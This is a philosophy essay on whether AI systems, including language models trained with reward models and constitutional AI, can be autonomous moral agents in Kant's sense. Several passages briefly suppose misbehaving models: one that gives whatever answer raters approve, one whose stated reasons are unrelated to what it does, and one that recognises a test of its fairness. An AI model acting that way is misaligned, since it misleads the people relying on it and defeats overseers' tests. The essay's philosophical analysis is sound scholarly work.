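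Critics attack the idea that a person binds herself to the moral law because it leads to a paradox. If her own act makes the law binding, the law binds her only if she performs that act, and it seems she could release herself with another. But Kant says that the law binds unconditionally. If she instead has a reason that requires her to bind herself, that reason already binds her, and she did not give it to herself. The problem also affects work on machines. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, derives a person's dignity partly from freely choosing to be bound by rules she has helped to make. This raises the question of what binds someone who chooses otherwise. In a related complaint, O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that Korsgaard's attempt to make agents the ultimate source of their own norms ends in arbitrariness.

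On Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading, the moral law is a fundamental principle of practical reason with no legislator, just as the laws of logic have none. We become aware of its authority when we form maxims, but we do not create it. Autonomy concerns particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. The moral law requires us to act as if we were giving universal laws through our maxims, and when a maxim fails this test, we have a duty not to act on it.

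Kant's wording often supports them. At 4:438 he says that a rational being must act *as if* it were a lawgiver, and at 4:440 he says that the principle of morality commands autonomy, which would be odd if the principle resulted from autonomy. The hardest passage for them is 4:431, where Kant says that the will is subject to the law because we must view the will as self-legislating. They answer that "the law" could mean any particular moral law. That is possible, but the sentence reads more naturally as a claim about why moral laws bind us at all.

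If they are right that nobody gave us the moral law, we cannot infer that someone else gave it to a machine just because the machine did not give it to itself. A person is under the moral law because it is a principle of her reason, so the question is whether a machine has that kind of reason, which is no easier to establish. Kleingeld (2023), in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, adds that practical reasoning and action for reasons are possible without the moral law, though morally good and evil actions are not. So a machine might make plans, weigh considerations and act on its conclusions without the moral law being a principle of its will.

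Benossi and Bernecker could keep their conception of autonomy and attribute it to someone other than Kant. But Kleingeld and Willaschek find it hard to make coherent sense of the idea that the will generates the law's binding force. If we cannot say what a human being does when she makes the law valid for herself, we are poorly placed to say that a robot could never do it.

### Rules that serve someone else's purpose

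Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with the purpose of a machine's rules. Programmers choose rules that they expect to make users happy. The user's happiness therefore determines the machine's "will" from outside, and its imperatives are hypothetical. At best, it acts like Kant's merchant, in conformity with duty but not from duty. Manna and Nath also think that an engineer who tried to program the categorical imperative would fail. She would have to encode it as a set of actions for reaching certain goals, which would turn it into a hypothetical imperative. (Their further claim that deterministic systems have no free choice is a separate objection.)

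This argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "if". Manna and Nath describe hypothetical imperatives as having an if-then form, but for Kant an imperative is hypothetical when it depends on an aim of the agent. "If you want customers to come back, charge fair prices" is hypothetical, but "If someone is drowning and you can save them, do so" is not, because its "if" introduces a circumstance rather than an aim. A program could therefore consist entirely of conditional instructions and contain no hypothetical imperatives.

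The programmer's purpose also does not determine whether a machine's law is its own. A father may teach his daughter to be honest because he thinks honest people get better jobs, but she may come to believe that she must not lie even when the truth would lose her a job. Manna and Nath's argument is stronger against a machine that aims only at user approval and is honest only when honesty gets approval. That machine would resemble Kant's merchant, who is honest because it is good for business, except that someone else would receive the profit.

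Fedotova goes further, arguing that we should not try to make a machine moral. Someone would have to choose its principle, and she thinks this would make the choice immoral. She recommends basing the design of AI on legal law that gives priority to human freedom and rights, and says that AI can conform to such law because it carries a "quasi-human will". Her objection has some force for contestable questions, such as how a machine should weigh frankness against kindness, but less for the moral law, which on Kant's view is no more up to the engineer than arithmetic is. Deciding that AI should put freedom and rights first also looks like a moral choice.

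### How norms enter a language model

Most of these writers have in mind a programmer who writes commands. Developers influence a language model's norms in several ways, some of them very different from writing commands.

During pretraining, when a network learns to predict text, it processes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and probably the *Groundwork*. To predict such text well, it has to learn a lot about how people apply norms, including norms that conflict. Developers select the text, but they do not decide at this stage which norms the network should follow. Its norms come from millions of writers, hardly any of whom meant to give a law to a machine, so it is difficult to say who gave the network its law. But this doesn't make the network autonomous, because Kant also considers a will heteronomous when it is determined by an appetite rather than by another person's law.

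In the feedback stage, developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and the training procedure uses its scores to change the language model's parameters. The model does not receive the scores as something it can enjoy, so their use does not show that it behaves well for the sake of a reward, which would be a textbook case of heteronomy. Training might produce a model that tells the truth, or one that gives whatever answer the raters would approve. These would correspond to different maxims, even if the raters could not tell the answers apart, and the use of rewards in training does not show which of them we have.

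Some developers also use written principles. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, described a method called constitutional AI. A model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of a written principle, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use these judgments in place of some human ratings. Most of the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons for the values the company wants Claude to have. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons, which Anthropic wants Claude to follow even when it cannot immediately answer an argument against them. The company hopes that Claude will endorse the values as its own, but it does not treat this endorsement as strong evidence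 that the values are right, because Claude was trained on the document.

When we teach people, we give them reasons, which they have some chance to judge and reject. Training makes the wanted answers more likely whether or not anything in the model has judged the reasons to be good, and it changes the same parameters that would have to do the judging. This seems to me the best argument that the law in present systems comes from someone else. It is less clear what to say about a model that reads the document's reasons in a conversation, since it can then examine them, although earlier training has influenced how it does so.

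The absolute prohibitions are not heteronomous merely because they hold regardless of argument. A woman may know that clever arguments for betraying a friend are usually bad and resolve not to act on them, even when she can't find the flaw. She is heteronomous only if her sole reason for the resolution is somebody's instruction, or a desire that the instruction serves.

### Being taught a principle as a child

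Children also acquire norms before they can judge them, partly through praise and punishment. Kant says that virtue "can and must be taught" (6:477), but he does not think that teaching makes a pupil's principles heteronomous. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that all our knowledge begins with experience but does not all arise from it (B1). A girl may learn from her teacher that there is no largest prime number, and if she follows the proof, she no longer has to take the teacher's word for it. Kant hopes for something similar in moral teaching. He warns teachers against holding up a well-behaved child as the standard, because a maxim of virtue has to come from the pupil's own practical reason, not from other people's conduct (6:480).

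The warning would count against a machine that could only imitate. But children begin by imitating too. A small boy may at first keep his promises because his mother is angry when he doesn't. If she later breaks a promise and he protests, "But you promised", he is holding her to the principle she taught him, so her say-so can hardly be what makes it binding in his eyes. The origin of a norm therefore does not settle why it binds the person who learned it.

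If a machine criticized its developer by the developer's own principles, that would not prove the machine autonomous, because the developer might have trained it to do so. The boy's protest alone does not prove that he is autonomous either. We give him more credit because we think his mother helped him use a capacity to reason that he already had. Benossi and Bernecker rely on this difference. They say that children have practical reason at least potentially, whereas robots lack all of its constitutive elements, and that even pain-like or desire-like behavior in a robot would result directly or indirectly from our programming.

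If this is right, robots fail to be moral agents because they lack practical reason, and the fact that we programmed them is at most a sign that they lack it. Someone who thinks training could produce practical reason will not accept that a robot lacks it just because we made the robot. The disagreement is then about whether something we made can have reason of its own, and Kant himself discusses a version of that question.

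### Vaucanson's automaton

The phrase "alien hand" comes from a passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:100–103) about whether human beings can be free if God created them. If God is the cause of our existence, our actions seem to have their ultimate ground in something entirely outside our control. Kant grants that this would destroy freedom if our actions in time belonged to us as things in themselves. We would then be automata, made and wound up by God, like the mechanical flute player that the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s. Self-consciousness would make us thinking automata, but we would be wrong to take our awareness of our own spontaneity for freedom. Although many of the causes of our actions would be internal, the last and highest would lie in an alien hand.

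Kant escapes this conclusion by denying that time belongs to things in themselves, so creation is not an early event in a causal series that leads to our actions. God creates us as we are in ourselves, but our actions in the sensible world are appearances, and Kant thinks it contradictory to call God the creator of appearances. God therefore causes the existence of the beings who act but not their actions, and being created does not affect their freedom. Kant admits that this solution is difficult and hard to present clearly, but says that the alternatives are no better (5:103). One difficulty is that if God creates a being as it is in itself, God would seem to create its intelligible character too, which on Kant's theory is the ground of everything it does.

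Benossi and Bernecker thus take a phrase that Kant used to describe what *people* would be if time belonged to things in themselves, and apply it to robots. Kant does not reply that people have no maker. To show that a robot is a mere automaton, they would have to show that there is nothing more to it than its mechanism in time, and its having a maker does not show that. (Whether Kant can treat the physical mechanism of a robot differently from that of a human body is a further question.)

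But God creates things in themselves, while an engineer rearranges existing materials at a particular time and by physical means. For Kant, her work is one more cause in the sensible world, like the bad company that helped form the malicious liar's character. If a being is free as it is in itself, such causes cannot take its freedom away, but nothing Kant says in this passage suggests that they could give freedom to a being that lacked it.

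### Bringing a person into the world

Parents also produce a child by physical means, a case Kant discusses in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:280–281). He says that a child is a person, and that we cannot form any concept of how a physical operation could produce a being with freedom. He concludes that, from the practical standpoint, we have to regard procreation as bringing a person into the world without its consent. Parents therefore owe it to the child to make it content with its condition, as far as they can. They may not destroy the child as if they had manufactured it, or treat it as their property. In a footnote, Kant adds that we cannot comprehend how God could create free beings either, but that the categorical imperative proves, for practical purposes, that we are free.

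Kant regards children as free, although he accepts that no one can explain how a physical process could produce a free being. In these two passages, then, he concedes that a being can be free despite this gap in explanation and despite having been brought into existence by someone else. A machine therefore could not be excluded merely because someone built it or because no one can explain how assembling circuits would produce freedom.

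In the passage on parents, Kant says that a free being cannot be a product that someone makes. If engineers' work did bring a free being into the world, they would no more have made its freedom than parents make their child's. They could not write a specification for that freedom or test whether they had succeeded. Parents don't need a test, since Kant counts a newborn as a person long before it can reason, presumably because it is the child of persons. Engineers cannot appeal to anything like that. Kant's proof in the footnote starts from our own consciousness of the moral law. A machine with the same consciousness could apply the proof to itself, but we could not check from outside that it had this consciousness. If engineers did have good grounds to regard a machine as a person, then by Kant's reasoning about parents, having built it would give them obligations to it and would not make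 it their property.

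## The view that a moral agent must feel respect for the law

Dieter Schönecker argues, in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker, that we become conscious of being bound by the moral law through a feeling, and that computers have no feelings. If he is right, who built a machine and where its principles came from make no difference to whether it is a moral agent. He thinks there is also a quicker argument, that physical laws determine what a computer does and Kant's morality requires freedom from such laws. But he considers that argument obvious to anyone who knows a little Kant, and prefers the one about feeling, which often goes unnoticed.

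### Respect

In a footnote at 4:401, Kant says that reason itself produces respect in us by means of a concept, unlike all feelings that come down to inclination or fear. Hunger and fear, for example, arise because something affects our bodies or threatens us. Respect is still a little like fear, because we are subject to the law whether or not it suits our self-love, and a little like inclination, because we also impose the law on ourselves. Kant adds that when we respect a person, we really respect the law of which she gives us an example.

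In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant explains how respect for the law arises (5:72–78). The law checks our inclinations, which is painful, and it humbles our conceit in treating our own wishes as if they had authority. Kant says his spirit bows before an ordinary man whose character is more upright than his own, even if Kant holds his own head high. The feeling is also positive, because we esteem what humbles us.

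Kant needs the feeling of respect to explain how reason can move a human being to act. Schönecker thinks every beginner knows this, and that the feeling's more important function is to let us know that the law binds us.

### The argument from moral feelings

His argument has five steps:

1. Finite rational beings have inclinations that may oppose the moral law, so they meet it as a command.
2. They recognize the binding force of this command through the feeling of respect.
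3. Feelings have a felt quality. There is something it is like to have one, and a feeling that nobody feels is not a feeling.
4. Computers have no states with a felt quality.
5. Computers therefore cannot understand the categorical imperative, and have no practical reason.

Schönecker calls Kant a moral intuitionist, someone who holds that we know the moral law is valid through a kind of self-evidence, not by inference. This concerns only the law's validity. A woman who wonders whether she may lie to get a loan finds out by reasoning alone that her maxim could not be a universal law, but it is through respect that she recognizes she *must* not act on it. Schönecker connects this recognition with the fact of reason, since Kant denies that anyone can deduce the law's validity. On Schönecker's reading, the law is not valid *because* we feel respect, so the woman would not escape her duty by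 becoming callous. A computer might run the same test and get the right answer, but on his view it would not understand what a command is.

Kant's footnote gives some support to the claim that we recognize the law's force through respect. He writes there, "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I cognize with respect." But "with" may mean only that respect accompanies the recognition. Kant also describes respect in the footnote as the law's effect on us, although he then uses the word for the consciousness that the law determines our will, which is closer to what Schönecker needs.

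Better support comes from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:399–403), where Kant lists four predispositions that make human beings receptive to the concept of duty. Moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Conscience is practical reason holding a person's duty before her and acquitting or condemning her. Love of one's neighbor is a feeling we cannot summon at will, though Kant thinks helping people tends to produce it. Respect for oneself is an esteem for one's own being that the law within us forces from us. Kant says nobody has a duty to acquire these predispositions, because without them we could not have duties at all. *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect* points out that he had earlier identified moral feeling with respect, and treats them under separate headings only in this late work.

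Kant writes that a person must have respect for the law within himself in order even to think of a duty (6:403), which is very nearly Schönecker's claim. However, he also says that our awareness of the predispositions follows from consciousness of the moral law, as its effect on the mind (6:399). We often recognize a cause by its effect, but if we have to be conscious of the law before it can affect us, the feeling can't be how we first recognize the law. The texts make respect indispensable to human morality, but they do not settle whether it is how we know that the law binds us.

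### What Mary learns

Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment to argue that computers lack feelings. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about color vision from black-and-white books and television, including what happens in people's brains when they see red. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If so, her complete physical knowledge left something out, and physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. Schönecker concludes that a mental state is not identical with any physical or functional state. He adds that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

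The case of Mary does not support that last claim. Mary studies the brains of people who see red, but her description leaves out what seeing red feels like. If she had inferred from this omission that the feeling did not exist, she would have concluded before her release that nobody had ever seen red. So even if a complete description of a computer mentions no felt quality, we cannot infer that the computer feels nothing.

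The Mary case does help Schönecker against someone who says that a machine must feel respect because one of its states has the same function as respect has in us. If felt quality is something beyond function, this does not follow. But it is then also harder to rule out feeling by inspecting a machine, and the case does not help us decide which physical systems feel.

Near the end of the chapter, Schönecker offers a different reason. He grants that if minds evolved out of unconscious matter, one might also arise in a computer. He thinks this is very unlikely, because even a single biological cell is extremely complex and a computer is primitive by comparison. He concludes that we have no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This argument supports only the weaker conclusion that computers probably do not have practical reason, not that they *cannot* have it.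 A language model with billions of parameters is far more complex than a sewing machine, but the weather is complex too, and nobody thinks that it feels anything. Without an account of what kind of complexity matters, we cannot conclude much from the comparison either way.

Jackson no longer accepts the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* dates his change of mind to the late 1990s and notes that other philosophers still defend the argument. In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson says that he has "capitulated" to physicalism. When Mary sees a tomato, her experience represents the tomato as red. He thinks the argument goes wrong when we are tempted to infer that the experience itself has a special property of redness, which she has now discovered. He compares this to inferring that there are fairies from the fact that someone believes in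 them.

Jackson still has to explain how seeing a red tomato differs from merely believing that one is there. He answers that experience represents in a special way. It gives a lot of detail at once about color, shape, position and movement, and we cannot separate the color from the shape. It represents these things immediately, without our having to read about them first, and it represents objects as affecting us. It also has its own role in changing what we believe. Jackson thinks that a state with all these features automatically has a feel. On his view, Mary gains the ability to recognize, remember and imagine seeing red, not knowledge of a new fact. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he considers the possibility that we learn little from science about the intrinsic nature of the world. He hopes this "Kantian" skepticism, as he calls it, is mistaken, but argues that even if it were true, it would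 give us no reason to think Mary learns something new about how things are.

On this account, a computer with the right kind of representations would feel something, and we could in principle find out by studying how it works. But Jackson is writing about sensory experience, and respect does not represent anything as having a color or a shape. He mentions that people doubt his approach for some bodily sensations, because disliking a pain may be part of how it feels. The same doubt seems to apply to respect, which consists largely in being humbled. Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* also reports a general objection from the philosopher Torin Alter, that even if experience is nothing but representation, physicalists must still deal with a version of the Mary case about that kind of representation. Schönecker could therefore keep using the case, but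 he needs an argument that Jackson, who invented it, is wrong about it.

### A feeling that comes from reason

Schönecker also argues that reason produces respect and that reason, on his reading of Kant, is not a natural entity. If so, a computer might feel something like pain or pleasure and still be incapable of respect.

Nothing in this argument favors brains over computers. If reason is not natural, neurons explain it no better than circuits do, yet Schönecker thinks that human beings have it. The argument also makes the appeal to feeling unnecessary, because anyone who already knew that a computer had no reason could conclude that it had no practical reason without asking what it feels.

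### The holy will

Kant says that we cannot attribute respect to a supreme being, or to any being free of sensibility, because in such a being sensibility could not hinder reason (5:76). A holy will therefore has practical reason without respect. This poses a difficulty for any argument that a computer lacks practical reason because it lacks feeling. If the computer feels nothing, it may have no inclinations for the law to restrain, and respect would then have no function.

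Schönecker sees the problem and asks whether a computer that always followed a moral algorithm would have a perfectly good will. He answers that it would not, because a computer wills nothing, unlike a holy being, which wills the good. Willing is an intentional state, meaning a state directed at something, and he denies that computational states are intentional. He concedes that all of this is highly disputed. He also finds it hard to say what it means for a holy will to act for the sake of the law without any feeling in between.

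The reply may be correct, but it replaces feeling with intentionality as what computers lack. Someone who believes a program can represent a rule and act on it will want an argument against that belief, and the absence of feeling does not provide one.

### Moral zombies and psychopaths

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, also argues that a moral agent must feel, but for different reasons from Kant's. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly as the person does but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, insults people and betrays its friends, all without sympathy or guilt. She thinks that the algorithms that now help decide who gets a job or goes to jail resemble moral zombies in a limited way. She argues that neither can be a moral agent, because moral agents govern themselves by reasons and answer to others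 for what they do, and both capacities require sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain.

Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she tells it that it is hurting her. Since the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason. A robot that carries someone's groceries is likewise following an instruction, because it does not know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them. Its so-called values are only items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

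Véliz calls her position Humean, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without sentiments. Kant agrees that a human being needs a feeling, but he thinks reason can produce it. He would also deny that we need to know what pain is like to recognize a duty. A borrower can see that he ought not to make a lying promise just by testing his maxim. A torturer, meanwhile, knows what pain is like and inflicts it anyway. Véliz can accept this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary, not that it is sufficient, and she suggests that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary too.

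Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This is true of a program that ranks job applicants, but people can now give a language model a reason and get a different answer. A moral zombie would by definition change its mind whenever a human being would. Her argument therefore depends on two further claims that she asserts: that a consideration can be a reason only for someone to whom it matters, and that mattering has to involve feeling. Someone who thinks that caring consists in how a being deliberates and acts would reject the second.

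She also has a practical worry that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful in assigning blame, but it is not evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. A manager can share responsibility for what an employee does even though the employee is a moral agent.

Véliz cites psychopaths to show that general intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but they feel no remorse. She follows the philosophers Neil Levy and Michael McKenna, who hold that people unable to appreciate moral reasons are not fully responsible. Many people consider psychopaths fully responsible, however, and courts regularly convict them. If those verdicts imply full moral responsibility, then blunted feeling does not remove moral agency, and the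 views of both Véliz and Schönecker face a serious objection.

Kant could reply that these people lack sympathy but not respect. He describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering but can still help them from duty (4:398). He also says that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling, and that anyone who did would be morally dead (6:400). On this view, a psychopath who knows that he ought not to steal has at least a trace of moral feeling, and a psychopath with none could not have duties.

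This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because anyone we hold responsible will count as having the feeling. Another difficult case is a severely depressed man who feels nothing today but keeps his promise because he knows he should. Schönecker allows that a feeling can exist as a disposition while nobody is feeling it, so he could say the man still has respect in this sense. He would then have to explain how an unfelt disposition lets the man recognize his duty today. If remembering earlier feelings is enough, respect need not be present each time someone recognizes the law.

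### The "I think"

Other writers hold that computers lack self-consciousness. Kant says in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations (B131–132). If one person sees only a door and another sees only a window, neither sees a house. To see a house, a single person has to combine the two representations and be able to recognize both as hers. Kant calls this self-consciousness apperception. It does not require her to think about herself all the time. Someone absorbed in a novel is not thinking "I am reading", but can say so if a friend asks.

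If Kant is right, apperception also matters for moral agency. A woman who keeps her promise has to combine the principle, the promise and what she is about to do. Without a subject who can combine them, nothing could represent a law to act on, and so there would be no will.

Richard Evans, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, has tried to build part of Kant's theory of the mind into a computer program. He describes the Apperception Engine in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker. The program receives a sequence of sensor readings and constructs a theory to explain them, in which objects persist over time and change according to general laws. One part of the program groups the readings, a neural network brings them under concepts, and another part searches for rules. Each part can work by any method, as long as the combined result satisfies conditions of unity that Evans takes from Kant.

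Evans acknowledges that the program leaves out several things. It receives all its input at once, whereas Kant describes a mind that makes sense of experience as it arrives. It can represent one region as lying inside another, but not three-dimensional space. Its logic has no negative judgments and no judgments about what is possible or necessary. Most importantly here, it has no self-consciousness. Evans says it is meant to achieve the synthetic unity of apperception, the combining of representations into a whole, but not the analytic unity, the ability to attach "I think" to each of them. He plans to let the program perceive some of its own activity, so that it would have to construct a theory of what it was doing.

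Sorin Baiasu, in another chapter of Kim and Schönecker, argues that a program of this kind would not be a cognitive agent. (Evans does not claim in his chapter that it would.) We count the rising mercury in a thermometer as representing a change in temperature, but the thermometer does not. A cognitive agent counts its *own* states as representing the world, and Baiasu thinks it can do so only if it could become conscious of them as its own.

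Baiasu compares the Kantian program to a thermostat that keeps a liquid from boiling. Because the boiling point falls with the air pressure, the device needs one rule for switching on the cooling and another that adjusts the first when the pressure changes. It has rules and constraints on its rules, but nobody would say that it is aware of anything. Baiasu argues that the program has the same structure and differs only in complexity. He concludes that rules for combining representations may be necessary for experience but are not sufficient.

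The thermostat shows that having rules about rules is not enough. Complexity may still matter, since a human brain may also be made of parts no more conscious than a thermostat. Evans's plan to let the program perceive its own activity would add something the thermostat lacks, but it is hard to say whether this would be self-consciousness or only another set of sensor readings. For the same reason, a language model does not meet Kant's condition just by writing "I think", and experiments on whether such models can report their own states do not by themselves show that a subject has those states.

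Reviewing *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Hyeongjoo Kim and Dieter Schönecker, Compston (2024) finds Evans's account of his experiment too unclear to evaluate. Compston also questions whether AI systems will *never* acquire self-consciousness, feelings or free will. Compston imagines a Kantian robot in a parking lot, turning what it senses into a world of lasting objects. It would not move, because nothing would give it a reason to. If someone gave it purposes, Compston adds, it would start to look around and act. For Kant, however, assigned purposes would supply only hypothetical imperatives, so even a fully self-conscious robot might have no practical reason in his sense.

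### Why Schönecker relies on feeling

Schönecker agrees that computers have no "I", but he doubts that thinking requires one. If thinking is essentially the combining of content, something has to do the combining, and he suggests that a computer's control unit might be enough, even if it is not aware of itself. He finds some support in Kant's objection to the premise, which Kant attributes to Descartes, that everything that thinks exists (B422n). "I exist" follows from "I think", but Kant denies that we can extend this to everything that thinks. Schönecker takes the denial to make sense if there can be thinking without an "I".

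Baiasu replies that someone who puts two balls next to two others sees the four as the result of adding only if she is aware of the two pairs and of putting them together. A calculator that displays "4" has merely gone through a mechanical process. A control unit could record each step, but Baiasu would presumably say that the record means something only to someone who reads it. Schönecker himself seems to have some sympathy with this view. He grants that representations may always be someone's, and he concludes that we should not use the word "think" for beings without an "I", which fits badly with his earlier suggestion. His case is stronger for feelings, because a pain must be felt by someone, while it may be an open question whether every thought has a thinker.

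He also considers the tempting argument that computers lack the power of judgment because they have only rules to work with. This power is the capacity to decide whether a particular case falls under a rule. Kant points out that if applying a rule always required a further rule, we would need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end (A133/B172). At some point a person simply has to see that the rule applies. Kant describes this ability as a talent that we can practice but not learn from instruction, and he calls the lack of it stupidity.

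Schönecker declines to defend this argument. He asks what judgment is based on, if not rules. It should not be chance, since a computer can also choose at random. Judgment may be a quick, unconscious weighing of considerations, but that weighing could follow rules we are unaware of.

He could have gone further, because the argument rests on a confusion between rules that someone consults in order to judge and rules that the underlying process follows. Kant's regress concerns the first kind. A neural network that recognizes dogs consults no definition of a dog, although every step of its calculation follows rules of arithmetic. Similarly, a doctor who recognizes measles at a glance may not consult a rule, although her brain follows the laws of chemistry. Kant says that examples sharpen judgment (A134/B173), and developers train neural networks on examples. Evans chose a neural network to serve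 as the power of judgment in his program.

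## The view that acting for reasons is enough

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that a machine could be autonomous in a broadly Kantian sense without feelings, sympathy or loyalty, if it had what they call the formal properties of agency. They object that AI researchers define autonomy as mere operational independence, a definition under which a household robot that cooked its owner's cat for dinner could count as autonomous. They compare this to a child who says that two and two make five and defends the answer as his autonomous choice. In their view, an autonomous choice needs a rational basis, and ethics is part of that basis.

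### Behavior with two explanations

For Hooker and Kim, an action is behavior that has, at least potentially, two kinds of explanation. One cites causes, such as the workings of a nervous system or a circuit, and the other cites reasons that the agent gives. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, since it isn't reasonable to suppose that the mosquito noticed its hunger and worked out that biting someone would satisfy it. A person's hiccup also has only a causal explanation, even though the person is capable of acting. If he then holds his breath to stop the hiccups, that has neurological causes too, but his reasoning also explains it. Hiccups are annoying, people have told him that holding one's breath helps, and he may as well try. His reasons can be bad, as long as it is reasonable to attribute them to him and they are coherent enough to explain why he held his breath.

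This theory comes from Kant through the standpoint reading of the two worlds, which Korsgaard defends. Hooker and Kim admit that the theory may not fully resolve the problem of free will. They ask readers to accept it as a premise and consider what follows from it.

Something can influence a person's behavior through his mind without being a reason for it. Hooker and Kim give the example of a man who avoids a bridge where he once had a serious accident. If he avoids it because driving there makes him nervous and he dislikes being nervous, he is acting, even if the bridge is as safe as any other route. If he gives no reason, the memory of the accident is merely a cause of his behavior. They say the output of a robot's neural network likewise causes the robot's behavior but is not a reason for it.

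### From coherence to ethics

Reasons that contradict each other explain nothing, so an agent's reasons must be coherent. Hooker and Kim derive ethics from this requirement by adding that a reason's validity cannot depend on who has it. Suppose a woman lies because deceiving people is convenient. If convenience justifies her lie, it justifies anyone's, so Hooker and Kim infer that when she chooses to lie for this reason, she also chooses that everyone should do the same. If everyone did, her lie would fail for the same reason as Kant's false promise, so she is adopting a policy that would defeat her own purpose. Hooker and Kim call the principle she violates the generalization principle.

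The principle permits some lies. When the Nazi police asked where Anne Frank's family was, employees in the building where the family was hiding said they had no idea. They lied to avoid tipping off the police, and they would have achieved this even if everyone with the same reason lied and the police believed none of them.

Hooker and Kim use a similar argument for respecting other agents' autonomy. Someone who interferes with another person's plans for certain reasons has to accept that others could have the same reasons to interfere with her own plans. She would then be endorsing interference with what she has decided to do, which Hooker and Kim regard as a contradiction. The principle allows some use of force. For example, a robot may drag a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed, because her plan was to cross only if no car was coming.

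None of these premises mentions human beings, so Hooker and Kim conclude that the principles bind machines and people equally. They also conclude that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically, because unethical behavior would not be action.

They do not claim that such machines exist, or that anyone can or should build them. They call the task extremely daunting and suggest that engineers may manage it only in limited domains such as driving or household chores. The machine would have to formulate its own plans, give coherent reasons for them, and run thought experiments about what would happen if everyone acted on those reasons. A language model can now write out such plans, reasons and thought experiments for many everyday cases. That is progress toward what they describe, but a model could write an excellent reason that was unrelated to what it then did.

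### Persons without sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a related conclusion from political philosophy. They start from John Rawls's claim in *Political Liberalism* that someone counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system with no experiences of any kind could in principle have both.

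The difficult part of the sense of justice is acting *from* its principles, which seems to require the right kind of inner motive. Rawls distinguishes this from merely acting in accordance with them, much as Kant distinguishes between acting from duty and acting in conformity with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what purpose the distinction serves. Rawls is worried about citizens who keep to fair terms while it suits them but would abandon those terms if they gained enough power. Their compliance is a problem because it is fragile, whatever it feels like to comply. An AI system that kept to the principles across the full range of political circumstances would therefore have what Rawls's theory needs. Researchers could test for this by simulating votes in which the system was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, though they would have to allow for the possibility that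 it recognized the test.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why a system without feelings could not have a conception of the good. An artist may devote herself to her work without caring whether she is happy, and her conception of a good life makes no reference to feelings. Similarly, a system might aim to learn as much as it can, and things would go better or worse for it as it succeeded or failed. A critic may reply that nothing can really be good *for* such a system, because it feels nothing about what happens to it. They answer that philosophers usually raise this worry on behalf of people who are being told by someone else what is good for them, and that it would be perverse to use it to overrule an agent that has specified its own good. The critic, however, doubts that the system is a subject whose judgment could be overruled.

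Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any present system has the two powers, or that future models will develop them by themselves. They think engineers would have to aim for them deliberately. They tentatively favor counting a system that had both powers as a person, while rethinking what such different kinds of persons would owe one another.

### Rawls's autonomy and Kant's

One objection to calling an AI system autonomous is that it gets its values from training. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that rational autonomy, for Rawls, is nothing more than the two moral powers. Education also limits which ways of life appeal to people, and we still regard them as autonomous, presumably in part because they can revise what they were taught. A system that could revise what it learned in training would be autonomous in the same sense.

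Kant asks for much more. In his terms, deciding for oneself how to live is setting ends. A woman who gives up banking for sailing because she has come to like the sea better has revised her conception of the good, but she still acts on a principle based on inclination. Rawls's sense of justice is closer to Kant's autonomy, since it can require people to act against their interests. But Rawls designed his theory for citizens who disagree about religion and metaphysics, and he deliberately avoids taking sides on such questions, including whether anyone has transcendental freedom. An AI system could therefore qualify as a person in Rawls's political sense while the question that mattered most to Kant, whether it has transcendental freedom, remained open.

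The difference also affects what it means to act from a principle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest several mechanisms that could do for an AI system what moral motivation does for people, including training, written instructions, and software that blocks forbidden actions. Suppose a shopkeeper's partner corrects every false bill before the customer sees it. The shop will treat its customers honestly however profitable cheating becomes, but the shopkeeper is not acting from honesty. Kant objected to motives such as sympathy partly because they agree with the moral law only by luck. A sufficiently robust mechanism might meet that objection, but it would not show that the agent did the right thing because it was right.

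The two authors could say that the software is part of the agent, as conscience is part of a person. They also point out that by Kant's own account we can never be certain of our motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof from a machine. This is a fair point about evidence, but Kant thinks there is a real motive that we fail to see, and his example of the merchant shows that he does not mean a reliable disposition.

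### Whose standpoint it is

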